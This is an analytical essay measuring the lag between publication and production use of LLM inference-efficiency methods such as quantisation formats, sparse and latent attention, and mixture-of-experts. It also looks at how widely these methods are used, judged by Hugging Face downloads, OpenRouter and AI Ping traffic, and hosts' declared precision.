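An industry group, the Open Compute Project, published the MXFP4 standard in September 2023. Nvidia's first chips with 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, the Blackwell generation, reached customers around the end of 2024. vLLM added routines for the related NVFP4 format in version 0.8.0, released in March 2025. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in MXFP4 on 5 August 2025, and vLLM and several hosting companies supported them the same day.

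vLLM could also run gpt-oss on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Hopper chips cannot multiply 4-bit numbers, so they get the saving in memory but not the faster arithmetic. Even on Blackwell, support remained incomplete. vLLM's *What is LLM Compressor?*, which documents a tool for converting models, states that vLLM can run the tool's MXFP4 models with 4-bit weights but not yet those with 4-bit activations as well.

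Hardware support alone was not enough to get 2:4 sparsity deployed quickly. Nvidia introduced support for the pattern with the A100 in May 2020 and kept it in later generations. vLLM first supported 2:4 models in version 0.4.3, released in June 2024, more than four years after the A100. Red Hat (2024) announced faster routines that combined 2:4 sparsity with FP8 that December, but no public record shows a large production language-model service using 2:4 sparsity.

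### Methods that need a new model

Google researchers described the modern mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer in January 2017. Sixty-two months later, in March 2022, Microsoft announced that its Translator service was adopting MoE models. vLLM added support in December 2023, when Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B and contributed code to run it.

Grouped-query attention, which shrinks the KV cache by sharing each key and value among several attention heads, went from publication to deployment in only two months. Google published it in May 2023, and Meta used it in the largest Llama 2 model in July.

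DeepSeek introduced latent attention, which compresses keys and values to shrink the cache, with its V2 model in May 2024, so its own deployment lag was zero. For other users, vLLM could run the model within weeks but did not add routines that exploit the smaller cache until February 2025. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, adopted the design in Kimi K2 in July 2025, 14 months after DeepSeek described it. The later Kimi K2.5 uses a specialised latent-attention routine called FlashMLA, which Kübler and colleagues tested in vLLM.

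DeepSeek's sparse attention spread faster. Yuan and colleagues described the block-based version in February 2025. DeepSeek released an experimental model with the token-selecting version on 29 September, and vLLM supported it the same day. According to vLLM, version 0.12.0 added support for it on AMD chips. Z.ai adopted the design for GLM-5 in early 2026, about five months after DeepSeek's release. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, built its own sparse attention for a model that vLLM supported in June 2026.

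### The lags compared

The table lists these dates, each followed by the lag in months. Use in production began on or before the production date shown. A blank cell means that the sources named here give no date, although one may exist.

| Method | Needs | First description | Working code | Documented production use | Default use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Software | May 2022, FlashAttention | By November 2022 (6), FlashAttention | | March 2023 (10), PyTorch |
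| PagedAttention | Software | June 2023, vLLM | June 2023 (0), vLLM | April 2023 (−2), vLLM launch post | June 2023 (0), vLLM |
| Speculative decoding | Software | November 2022, Leviathan and colleagues | June 2024 (19), vLLM | December 2024 (24), Leviathan and colleagues | |
| FP8 | Chip | September 2022, Nvidia, Arm and Intel | June 2024 (21), vLLM | December 2024 (27), DeepSeek | December 2024 (27), DeepSeek |
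| MXFP4 | Chip | September 2023, Open Compute Project | August 2025 (23), vLLM | August 2025 (23), OpenAI | August 2025 (23), OpenAI |
| 2:4 sparsity | Chip | May 2020, Nvidia | June 2024 (49), vLLM | | |
| Mixture of experts | Model | January 2017, Google | December 2023 (83), Mistral | March 2022 (62), Microsoft | With the model |
| Grouped-query attention | Model | May 2023, Google | | July 2023 (2), Meta | With the model |
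| Latent attention | Model | May 2024, DeepSeek | February 2025 (9), vLLM 0.7.1 | May 2024 (0), DeepSeek | With the model |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | Model | February 2025, Yuan and colleagues | September 2025 (7), vLLM | September 2025 (7), DeepSeek | With the model |

The median time from publication to working code is 6 months for the software methods and 23 months for those that need new chips. vLLM did not exist until June 2023, which inflates the lags for older methods, especially 2:4 sparsity and MoE.

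For model designs, the most useful comparison is how long another developer took to adopt them. Adoption took 2 months for grouped-query attention, 5 for DeepSeek's sparse attention, 14 for latent attention and 62 for mixture of experts (MoE), and the median was 9.5 months. The medians in the table come from too few cases to be reliable forecasts.

The pattern arises mainly because different kinds of methods require different work from operators. Someone has to write and test new code, but operators can then install it on machines they already own. Luu reports in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* that vLLM developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, or 64 a day. The project has released a new version about every two weeks since November 2025, so finished code reaches users quickly. Most of the delay comes earlier, while engineers turn a research prototype into code that works across models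 and chips.

Close cooperation can remove even that delay. The EAGLE and vLLM teams developed EAGLE 3.1 together and announced it in May 2026 with vLLM support already in place. The same month, vLLM's tool for training draft models added DFlash, less than five months after the paper.

Efficiency gains that require new chips take longer to reach production. Nvidia introduced its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell generations about two years apart, and operators keep using the chips they already own. If an operator replaced a fifth of its chips each year, a number format that only new chips support would take two and a half years to reach half of them. A growing company reaches that point sooner, because most of its chips are recent.

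A new model design can't be deployed until a developer trains a model with it. If a developer chooses a design once a year and then takes six months to train the model, a method published at a random time waits an average of six months for the next choice and another six for training. The inventor can avoid this wait by publishing the method together with the finished model. Adding a method to an existing model, as DeepSeek did with sparse attention, can also be quicker.

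Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models took far longer to reach production, even though Google had published the basic method. Before the chatbots of late 2022, few services had enough simultaneous users to fill the large batches that make MoE efficient. The need for a new training run was therefore probably only part of the reason for the delay.

### The 8-bit cache in vLLM

A feature can be available long before operators can rely on it, as happened with the 8-bit KV cache. vLLM offered it from version 0.3.0 in January 2024, and in July Red Hat promoted it as a way to potentially double the number of simultaneous requests. Operators only had to change one setting.

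In April 2026, Kübler and colleagues published a test in which a model running on a Hopper chip had to retrieve a piece of information hidden in a text of 128,000 tokens. The model succeeded 91% of the time with a 16-bit cache and 13% of the time with an 8-bit cache.

The fault was in how the chip added numbers. To produce one output, attention adds up weighted values from all the earlier tokens, over 100,000 of them in a long text. According to Hopper's documentation, the chip keeps the running total in 32 bits for 8-bit arithmetic, but in practice the total loses some precision. DeepSeek had the same problem earlier, while training V3.

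The effect resembles keeping a running total to three significant digits. Adding 1 repeatedly works until the total reaches 1,000. The next sum, 1,001, rounds back to 1,000, so the total stops growing. If the software instead adds the terms in groups of 100 and adds each subtotal to a more precise total, it counts every term.

The engineers' fix regularly moves the partial sums into a true 32-bit total, which raised the retrieval score from 13% to 89%. The extra work slowed prefill, and further tuning recovered the speed only for some models. In a small Gemma 4 model with unusually large attention heads, the part of prefill time that grows with the square of the prompt's length remained about 1.6 times as long as with 16 bits.

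The option also brought less speed than users might have expected. The engineers calculated how long a text had to be before 8-bit decoding became faster than 16-bit decoding:

| Model | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24,889 tokens | 7,010 tokens |
| gpt-oss-20b | 741,565 tokens | 7,659 tokens |

The earlier break-even text length for gpt-oss-20b was several times the longest text the model accepts, so the 8-bit cache saved memory but never made decoding faster for a single user. The improved result comes from quantising only the layers that attend to the whole text. The other layers attend to just 128 tokens, so converting their caches takes more time than it saves.

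The accuracy fault probably affected only some users between January 2024 and April 2026, because it was in the 8-bit version of FlashAttention-3, which came out in July 2024. It did the most damage in very long texts, so tests with short prompts would have missed it, and it does not occur on newer Blackwell chips. When FlashAttention-3 came out, PyTorch reported that its 8-bit error was 2.6 times smaller than that of an 8-bit baseline. That comparison did not show how well it would match 16-bit attention on a long retrieval task.

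The measured lag depends on whether it includes the fix. vLLM offered the FP8 cache 16 months after the format was proposed in September 2022, but the engineers published evidence that it worked at long contexts only 43 months after the proposal. They now recommend it as the starting point for many long-context services. Some models still need care. Kimi K2.5, for example, scored slightly but consistently lower with the 8-bit cache, and the engineers suggest calibrating it first to avoid this.

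Other features have had similar problems. Luu describes two faults in vLLM 0.20.0, released in May 2026. One stopped gpt-oss from working on Blackwell when the model was split across several chips, and the other sharply reduced DeepSeek V4's throughput on the GB200. The project released two emergency patches within days. At the time, it did not regularly test complete models on that hardware, but it now tests 17 combinations of model and chip every night. vLLM supported DeepSeek V4 when the model launched in April 2026, but the vLLM notes for version 0.22.0, released a month later, still list accuracy fixes and a "major hardening pass".

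Even a correctly implemented method may not be worth using. Kaitchup (*TurboQuant*, 2026) reports that the paper on TurboQuant, a low-bit cache method, was almost a year old when Google promoted it in a blog post, and argues that engines usually adopt a quantisation method only after a major laboratory publicises it in this way. vLLM had added TurboQuant by May 2026, when Kurtić, Goin and Marques tested it on four models in *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*. In speed tests on two of the models, its variants reached only 66–80% of the throughput of a 16-bit cache, while an 8-bit cache matched the 16-bit one.

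In an AMD test with 32 simultaneous users, each with 32,000 tokens of earlier text, TurboQuant delivered 1.63 times the throughput of an 8-bit cache. The smaller cache let the system keep the users' histories in memory, which raised the share of input it could reuse from 5.3% to 67.7%. AMD chose a test in which memory was scarce, so the result supports using TurboQuant for some agent services but not as a general default.

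### Methods in use before publication

Deployment can also come before publication, as it did with PagedAttention, the attention algorithm in vLLM. According to vLLM's launch post, the engine had already run Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, for about two months.

Meta may have done the same with grouped-query attention. It trained the Llama 2 models between January and July 2023, and Google's paper appeared in May. Meta could have chosen the design for its largest model before the paper appeared, perhaps by building on an older method that shares one key and value among all the heads. If so, the two-month lag in the table doesn't measure how quickly Meta acted on Google's paper.

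Companies often deploy their own methods before publishing them. Character.AI, for example, was using its small KV cache when it described the design in June 2024, but its post doesn't give the deployment date needed to calculate the lag.

For a method that one company publishes and another adopts, the recorded lag is

recorded lag = true lag + time from first use to disclosure

The 24 months for speculative decoding includes both the time from publication to deployment and the time from deployment to disclosure. If a Google product started using it in November 2023, for example, the true lag was 12 months and Google took another 12 to disclose it. Google employees invented the method, so the company could have used it before publication, although they describe its use in products as coming afterwards.

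Some methods are never published. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's reported halving of its costs came from new techniques or from published ones it had only just adopted.

Disclosure also depends on whether a company releases its model weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect its design, so DeepSeek and Meta could not have kept their attention methods secret after releasing the weights. A company that sells access only through its own service can keep its model design and serving software private. The table therefore shows the habits of open-weight developers better than those of the largest closed services.

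### Methods that never caught on

The table contains mostly successful methods, because more of their dates are recorded. This makes adoption look faster than it is. Suppose researchers publish ten methods at the same time, and three years later operators have adopted five of them, after 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 months. The median lag is 18 months for those five but more than 33 months for all ten, since the other five are still not in use after 36 months.

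2:4 sparsity lost much of its software support even though chips supported it, vLLM ran it and Red Hat published faster routines for it. In March 2026, *Refactor compressors, remove sparsity & CompressedLinear* (kylesayrs, 2026) proposed deleting sparse formats from a library that stores compressed models for vLLM. LLM Compressor's *int4 Weight Quantization of a 2:4 Sparse Model* warns that vLLM no longer supports one of the main 2:4 formats. The conversion tool dropped sparsity altogether "due to lack of hardware support and user interest".

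Nvidia's chips had accelerated the basic 2:4 pattern, which removes half the weights, since 2020. The larger problem was that removing that many weights often did too much damage. *SlideSparse* reports an experiment that fine-tuned Qwen3 with the same settings at three levels of sparsity. The original model averaged 54.0% on reasoning tests. Removing a quarter of the weights lowered the score to 51.6%, while the 2:4 pattern lowered it to 15.3%. Nvidia's chips accelerate only the 2:4 pattern, so engines normally run a model missing a quarter of its weights no faster than one with all of them.

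A study that treated working code as deployment would wrongly count 2:4 sparsity as a success with a lag of 49 months. It would also wrongly count AQLM, a low-bit quantisation method that vLLM included by version 0.4.2. mgoin and Ye later deleted it, along with 1,534 lines of code, in *Remove AQLM*. Other features have hardly any users. When matthewdouglas (2026) removed sparse routines from the quantisation library bitsandbytes in *Remove legacy sparse functionality*, a search found no independent program that called them.

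The table is also biased toward short lags for recent methods. As of December 2026, a method published that June could appear only if it was deployed within six months, while one from 2017 could appear with a lag of nearly ten years. This bias accounts for part of the apparent fall in lags, from 62 months for MoE to 7 or fewer for DeepSeek's attention methods. Better software and closer cooperation probably explain some of it too, but the table is not enough to determine how much.

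A fairer study would follow every inference method published in a given year for the same length of time. If a method had not yet been adopted, the study would record its lag as at least the time since publication. It would record when systems stopped using a method as well as when they first used it.

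## Counts of how widely the methods are used

The date of a method's first use shows only that one operator adopted it. Its effect on total computation depends on how much traffic uses it. If a share u of all traffic uses a method that makes that traffic k times cheaper, total cost falls by

saving = u × (1 − 1 ÷ k)

A 4× saving on 12% of traffic cuts the total by 9%. Most public counts only approximate the share of traffic that uses a method, because they record downloads, price listings or the traffic of one marketplace.

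### Downloads of quantised models

The largest count comes from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models account for 97.6% of downloads.

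Model pages often omit details such as quantisation, so four trained annotators labelled the 200 most downloaded models of each week by hand. These 2,875 models account for about half of all downloads. The table weights each model by its downloads.

| | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of quantised models | 0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Mean size (parameters) | 215 million | 827 million | 1.76 billion | 20.8 billion |

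The ratio of quantised to other downloads rose about 3.5× each year. At that pace, quantised models would pass half of all downloads around the end of 2026. This forecast is weak because it rests on three data points, but number formats for training spread at a similar speed. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* reports that two 16-bit formats each took about three years to reach half of new models and became the default within five.

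The 12.2% share of downloads that were quantised understates the share among language models, because the sample also includes image generators, speech models and text classifiers. Models that generate text made up 20.3% of downloads in 2025. If all the quantised downloads were text generators, 60% of text-generator downloads would be quantised. The true figure is probably lower, since people also quantise image and video models.

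Many quantised downloads probably go to personal computers rather than data centres. Groups that repackage other developers' models, often by quantising them, are now among the most popular sources on the site. One of them, lmstudio-community, accounts for 16.4% of downloads of models less than a year old. It serves users of LM Studio, a program for running models locally.

The median download was also small, at 406 million parameters in 2025, up from 326 million in 2023, so a few very large models account for most of the rise in the mean. If 1.6% of downloads were models the size of DeepSeek-V3, they alone would add nearly 11 billion parameters to the mean.

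Longpre and colleagues suggest that deployment may trail development by more than a year. They infer this from model sizes, since the models developers upload are larger on average than the models people download, and the gap is growing. This is weak evidence about efficiency methods, because many users may never need the largest models.

### What downloads leave out

One download can represent a hobbyist who asks a model ten questions or a company that serves millions of requests from a stored copy. Lambert and Brand (2026) add in *The ATOM Report* that cloud platforms may keep their own copies of popular models, while bots and automated software tests inflate the counts for small ones. For example, vLLM's tests download OPT-125M, an old model with very little real use.

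The count does not include closed models or the traffic of developers that serve their own open-weight models. For example, it would not have included the 168 billion tokens that DeepSeek generated in one day in early 2025.

The labels miss some quantised models too. The annotators recorded only the last step in a model's history, so a fine-tuned version of a 4-bit model counts only as fine-tuned. Models that operators download as 16-bit weights and quantise themselves also go uncounted. Some developers now release models in low precision from the start, as DeepSeek did with V3 and OpenAI with gpt-oss, and annotators may not have recorded these as quantised. Longpre and colleagues found no rise in distillation, but their method would miss a distilled model that someone else later quantised.

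### Mixture-of-experts models by downloads and by traffic

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models made up 1.6% of downloads in 2025, but their share is very different when measured by traffic. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied requests for open-weight models through AI Ping, a Chinese service that passes requests to many hosts. Lambert and Brand obtained monthly token counts for the ten most used open-weight models on OpenRouter.

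| Count | Period | MoE share |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, all models | January to August 2025 | 1.6% |
| Hugging Face downloads, models less than a year old | August 2024 to August 2025 | At least 3.8% |
| AI Ping requests, 16 model families | October to December 2025 | At least 57% |
| OpenRouter tokens, top ten open-weight models | January 2026 | At least 31% |

The last three figures are minimums because they include only DeepSeek's models. The share measured by downloads is so low because people mostly download models they can run at home. In Lambert and Brand's sample of about 1,500 language models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads. Few people have the hardware for a model with 671 billion parameters, but a handful of hosts can serve one to a very large number of users.

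The AI Ping data also show that a method can spread quickly as part of a popular model. DeepSeek-V3.2, which uses sparse attention, received about 25% of the requests in the last quarter of 2025. DeepSeek had released the first model with this design only at the end of September. Hosts and users did not have to choose sparse attention, because it came with the model they wanted.

Other users switch slowly. Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model released in September 2024, was still among the most requested models on AI Ping more than a year later. Li and colleagues suggest that companies keep a model that has passed their own tests, even after a better one comes out. But on OpenRouter, Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, although zero means only that no Meta model was in the top ten.

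Both services are small and unusual samples. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure of use because it has a limited range of users and favours models that are hard to get elsewhere. Mozilla.ai's *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out that OpenRouter also leaves out models that people run on their own machines, most of which are small. OpenRouter says its largest study covered 100 trillion tokens in total. By March 2026, China alone was processing over 140 trillion tokens a day, according to official data in *Token-Operations-Oriented Inference Optimization Techniques for Large Models* (2026).

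Lambert and Brand find that downloads and other usage data show broadly the same trends. That may be true of which developers lead, but the trends for MoE clearly differ. For hosted open-weight models, the traffic counts are the better guide, because computation depends on how many tokens a model processes, not on how often it is downloaded.

### The precision that hosts declare

OpenRouter lists a number format for each hosted version of a model. Its *PublicEndpointQuantization* has nine possible labels, which range from 4-bit integers to 32-bit floating point and include "unknown". Counting these labels would show how many hosted versions use each format, but not how many tokens are processed in each.

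Hosts label their own offers, and outsiders have trouble checking the labels. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) tested 96 offers of 13 open-weight models by asking for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound". The answers matched the advertised model in 92 cases. One offer, listed as Llama 4 Maverick in 8 bits, turned out to be Gemma 4, although the host denied it. Two of the other three mismatched offers were listed without a precision. The test identifies only the model, so a match does not confirm the number format.

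Precision can differ between hosts of the same model. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) describes two hosts of the same model families. One documented its versions as 8-bit and 4-bit, and the other documented its versions as 16-bit. The responses did not include the precision. A single label can also be ambiguous. In tests for *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, DeepSeek's own V4 Flash service was listed as 8-bit and two other hosts' services as 4-bit, though DeepSeek trained the model for 4-bit expert weights. The model mixes the two formats, which may explain the difference.

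Models labelled 4-bit do not always save money either. The same tests used 30 difficult mathematics problems, each run three times. For GLM 5.2, which Z.ai released in 8 bits, one host's 4-bit version had a 32% lower price per output token but cost 11% more per solved problem. Its answers were longer, and some reached the token limit before finishing. The sample is small enough that a few such answers can change the result substantially.

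Another operator, Umans, tried a 4-bit version of GLM 5.2 that needed 420 GB of memory instead of 744 GB. It withdrew that version after about four days because users reported that its reasoning broke down. Anyone counting deployments during those days would have recorded a successful adoption.

Price lists can also understate the use of prefix caching. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a post by the makers of a price index, reports that only about one in five of 1,752 listed offers includes prompt caching, which saves 66% on average where offered. But vLLM has enabled prefix caching by default since January 2025, so a host can use it without giving customers a discount. Actual use is probably well above 20%.

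None of these sources gives a good estimate of the share of production tokens at each precision. Usage reports from serving engines could cover companies that run their own models, which marketplace data omits. Both these reports and company surveys would need to weight each installation or company by its traffic, because otherwise a firm with ten users would count as much as one with ten million.

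### Frontier capability on a consumer graphics card

How long frontier capability takes to reach ordinary hardware indirectly measures the methods' combined effect. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models overall with the best open-weight models that fit on a single top-end gaming GPU. It fitted a trend line to each group's scores and measured the average time between the lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
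|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people vote between two answers) | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, which fits on an RTX 5090 card costing under $2,500, scored 74% in July 2025. Small models take longer to catch up on LM Arena, which is consistent with Epoch AI's warning that developers often tune them for particular benchmarks. The lag in everyday use may therefore be longer than the lag on those benchmarks.

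Quantisation lets much larger models fit on an RTX 5090, which has 29.8 GiB of memory. Epoch AI reserves 6.6 GiB for the KV cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 GiB for software, which leaves room for about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits but only about 11 billion at 16 bits. Long reasoning lowers the limit because it needs a larger cache. Epoch AI estimates that a 20,000-token answer would need about 15 GiB of cache, leaving room for roughly 25 billion parameters at 4 bits.

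This lag differs from the deployment lag of a single method, because a small model that matches last year's frontier may combine a new training recipe with an attention design that is several years old. Part of the progress came from hardware, since the previous card, the RTX 4090, had only 24 GB of memory and was limited to models of about 28 billion parameters.

As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, included no newer estimate for consumer cards. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October, it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The lag for models that run on a single card must be at least as long on the same measure, because the best open-weight model may be too large to fit on one.

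*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks open-weight models that can run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, the most Apple offered throughout the period. Their best score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but the index has no natural unit, so a score of 47 does not mean 4.7 times the capability of a score of 10.

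The first large jump came in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120B, which combines 4-bit weights with a mixture-of-experts design that uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token. It generated 40 to 60 tokens per second, compared with 8 to 12 for a dense 70-billion-parameter model on the same generation of laptop. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 47 when Artificial Analysis tested it at full precision. It fits on a laptop only if most of its experts are stored at about 2 bits, and that version would probably score somewhat lower.

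Qwen3.6 27B, a dense model released in April 2026, scored 46, and its weights need 15 GB at 4 bits. Under Epoch AI's memory assumptions, it would also fit on a single RTX 5090 gaming card. Its score was within one point of that of the best model that would fit on a laptop with four times the card's memory.
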